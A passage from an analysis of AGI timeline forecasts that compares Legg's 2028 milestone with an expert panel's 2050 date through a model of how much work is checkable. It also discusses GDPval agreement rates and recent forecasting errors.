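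The revised RL Feasibility Index gives between 25% and 50% of digital tasks a verification score of 7 or more, so 25% is a reasonable starting value for c. The panel's definition sets f at 90%. Legg's definition doesn't set a figure, but using 90% for both makes them easier to compare.

| | Legg's minimal AGI by the start of 2028 | Panel's AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time needed if 25% of tasks are checkable | 4 months | 8 years |
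| Change in date if the share is 50% | 2 months earlier | 5 years earlier |
| Change in date if the share is 15% | Less than a month later | 1.5 years later |

The last two rows keep the halving time from the first row and change only the share. Doubling the share from 25% to 50% moves the panel's date five years earlier, but the two forecasts are 22 years apart. In this model, the forecasts differ mainly in how quickly AI learns hard-to-check work, and much less in how much of that work there is.

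The real difference in expected speed is probably smaller than the gap between 4 months and 8 years, because the two milestones are defined so differently. Legg's milestone requires the ability of an ordinary person, whereas the panel's requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals. The model also assumes that AI can't yet do any hard-to-check tasks, although progress on GDPval suggests it can already do many.

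The average checkable share can also be misleading under the panel's definition. AI has to meet the standard in every occupation, so the date depends on the least checkable one. If only 5% of a chief executive's tasks were checkable, the same formula would give an AGI date almost three years later than a share of 25% would.

Hard-to-check work could also delay agreement that the milestone has arrived. The panel's question is whether more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. Two experts agreed on only about 71% of GDPval comparisons, so showing that AI beats the best professionals at strategy or teaching would take many reviews and perhaps years of results. The definition also leaves out the cost of checking, so AI could meet it while firms still paid people to review everything it produced.

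Recent forecasting errors are a reason to consider earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The panel's median expert made a similar error, predicting that the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

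That measurement comes from software tasks with clear success criteria. It is good evidence that the panel was too cautious about checkable work, but much weaker evidence that its date of 2050 is too late.
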